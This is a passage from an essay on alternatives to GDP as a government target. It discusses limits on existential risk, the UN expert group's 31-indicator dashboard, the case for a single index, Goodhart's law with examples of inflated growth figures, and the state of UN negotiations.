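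| A country fells a forest and spends the money | Rises | Rises slightly | Rises | Falls |
| The risk of nuclear war doubles | No change | No change | No change | No change |

### Growth within a limit on risk

A government could deal with the last row separately, by maximising long-run growth on condition that

yearly risk of existential catastrophe ≤ limit

Cowen treats human rights as a limit of this kind. He also gives extinction special weight but doesn't say how much. A numerical limit would make his position definite.

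The choice of risk limit greatly affects civilisation's chances of survival. With a limit of one in 1,000 a year, the chance of surviving could be as low as 90 per cent over a century and 37 per cent over a thousand years. With a limit of one in 10,000, those chances would be at least 99 and 90 per cent. If meeting the stricter limit would reduce growth by a tenth of a percentage point and the government refuses, it has implicitly judged the extra safety to be worth less than that growth.

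Limits like this exist on a smaller scale. American nuclear regulators aim for less than a one-in-10,000 chance a year that any one reactor will suffer serious damage to its core. But with about 95 reactors, the country could still face nearly a 1 per cent chance each year that one of them does. A limit on each project doesn't limit the total risk, so a growing economy with more laboratories and power stations would need to make each of them safer to keep that total from rising.

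Engineers can estimate the risk from a reactor by studying how often its valves and pumps fail. Nobody has comparable data on nuclear war or engineered plagues. Informed estimates of these risks can differ by a factor of ten or more, so a government that wanted more growth could pick a low one. A limit on risk would therefore work best as specific rules, such as rules on which viruses laboratories may create or how many people must confirm a missile warning. Models of growth and risk can help governments choose those rules, but they can't show whether a country is below its limit.

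### Separate targets

A government could also abandon the single total and ask what it owes each person, as Callard suggested. Whatley's list of alternatives to Cowen's model includes the capabilities approach of Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which aims to give everyone real freedom to live a life they have reason to value. Either approach could produce a set of standards for health, schooling, safety and so on, each to be met in its own right.

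Even Cowen sometimes writes as if he had several targets. In the Conversations with Tyler interview, Wiblin read out a passage from the book in which Cowen names three key questions: how to raise the growth rate, how to make civilisation more stable, and how to deal with environmental problems. Cowen agreed that it was a key passage. If growth were defined as sustainable growth, the second and third questions would be part of the first, but listing them separately makes it harder for a government to neglect them.

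The UN group's main proposal is a dashboard of 31 indicators, including household income, healthy life expectancy, loneliness, murders, greenhouse gas emissions and the share of people who think that most others can be trusted. The group mostly chose indicators of results and left out influences on well-being, such as research and innovation. The dashboard would detect many losses that GDP misses, but none of its indicators measures whether people can vote, or whether courts and legislatures can restrain a government. The group may have left these out partly because governments have to agree to the dashboard, and many of the people it consulted warned against politically sensitive indicators. The dashboard measures peace by deaths in conflict, which will stay close to zero in most countries until a war begins.

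Separate targets also don't show whether a country is better off overall when one indicator improves and another gets worse. We could say it was better off only if nothing had declined, but with 31 indicators that will almost never happen. This is the problem of Pareto improvements again, with goods in place of people. Separate targets also suit politicians, because even a bad government could almost always point to something that had improved. If each indicator were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, the chance that all 31 would fall in the same year would be less than one in two billion.

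A government could set minimum standards, such as every child learning to read and every home having clean water, and maximise growth once it has met them. This works better for basic needs, which a country can meet in full, than for safety from catastrophe, which people can always use more of. A poor country may also be unable to afford every standard at once.

### The case for one imperfect number

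When ul Haq was planning the HDI, Sen objected that a single number couldn't capture something as complicated as human development. Ul Haq replied that he needed a measure with "the same level of vulgarity" as output, because people would admire a large set of tables and then go back to using GDP. The UN group agrees that GDP's narrowness is also a strength, since a single figure is easy to explain and to compare between countries and over time.

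GDP figures also arrive quickly. Most rich countries publish them every quarter, and the press soon reports a recession. Data for several of the UN group's indicators arrive two to four years late, so a different party may be in office before voters can see that a government has failed and punish it.

GDP also works well for comparing countries at very different levels of income. Jones and Klenow found a correlation of 0.98 between output per person and their measure of welfare. The correlation is so high mainly because the countries in their study range from extremely poor to very rich. For a typical country, the two measures still differed by about 35 per cent. That is a small error when comparing Malawi with France but a very large one for a government choosing between two policies, since hardly any policy changes output by that much.

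Cowen's actual target, the highest rate of growth that can last for generations, also can't be measured as quickly as GDP. Nobody can tell from one quarter's figures whether growth will last. A government can raise GDP before an election by borrowing and spending, even if the gain soon fades. To judge whether it has raised sustainable growth, voters would need forecasts about institutions, research and the risk of war, and those forecasts are as open to dispute as the weights in any index.

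### When a measure becomes a target

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments rely on them for control. People usually state Goodhart's law more simply: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

This can happen when officials report false figures. In 2022 the economist Luis Martínez compared countries' reported growth with the growth in their night-time lights, measured by satellite. He estimated that autocracies exaggerate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent. In 2017 the governor of China's Liaoning province admitted that local governments there had inflated their financial figures for several years.

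Officials may also report honest figures but pursue activity that does little good. In *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP*, Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon (2026), former leaders of Iceland and Scotland, point out that GDP rises when people fell a forest or clean up an oil spill, but not when a parent cares for a child. An oil spill may not raise GDP overall, though, because the clean-up crew might otherwise have produced something else, and the spill may shut down fishing and tourism. Governments don't cause oil spills to raise GDP, but they may neglect to prevent them, because prevention costs money now and nobody sees the disaster it averts.

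Other measures can go wrong in the same way. A government could raise its HDI by keeping teenagers in schools that teach them nothing. Pritchett thinks many countries have already done this without any such target. The World Bank used to rank countries by how easy it was to do business in them, and some governments tried to climb the ranking. The Bank abandoned it in 2021 after investigators found that staff had altered the data for several countries, including China and Saudi Arabia.

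Faking growth in GDP, life expectancy, night-time light and tax revenue all at once is harder than faking growth in just one of them. So there is a good case for watching many indicators, even if a government aims at only one, and for investigating when they diverge.

### Where the United Nations stands

UN member states asked for measures beyond GDP in 2024, and the Secretary-General appointed the expert group in May 2025. In its report a year later, the group didn't propose abandoning GDP and credited it with helping to pay for health systems and schools. Close to half of the dashboard's 31 indicators come from the Sustainable Development Goals, which countries already report on, so many countries could start using it soon. According to the United Nations (2026), Mexico has matched 21 of the indicators to its own statistics. Britain already tracks 59 measures of well-being.

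The group wanted a small number of headline figures to go with the dashboard but couldn't agree on any. It described two possibilities. One would start with household income per person and adjust it for how equally people share it. The other would then lower the result if health, the environment or something else fell short of a benchmark, such as the world median. This resembles Jones and Klenow's method and has the same difficulty with weights. Researchers have estimated how much income people would give up for a longer life, but not how much they would give up for many of the other goods.

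Bizikova and Adhikari reviewed reactions to the report and found the same split among commentators. Some think only a single index can compete with GDP, while others fear it would repeat GDP's mistake of reducing well-being to one figure. Governments are divided too. A September 2026 paper summarising more than 160 submissions recorded support for a single index, for a few headline figures and for none at all. On 10 November the United Nations announced that talks were resuming under Spain and Malaysia, with consultations first and then negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.
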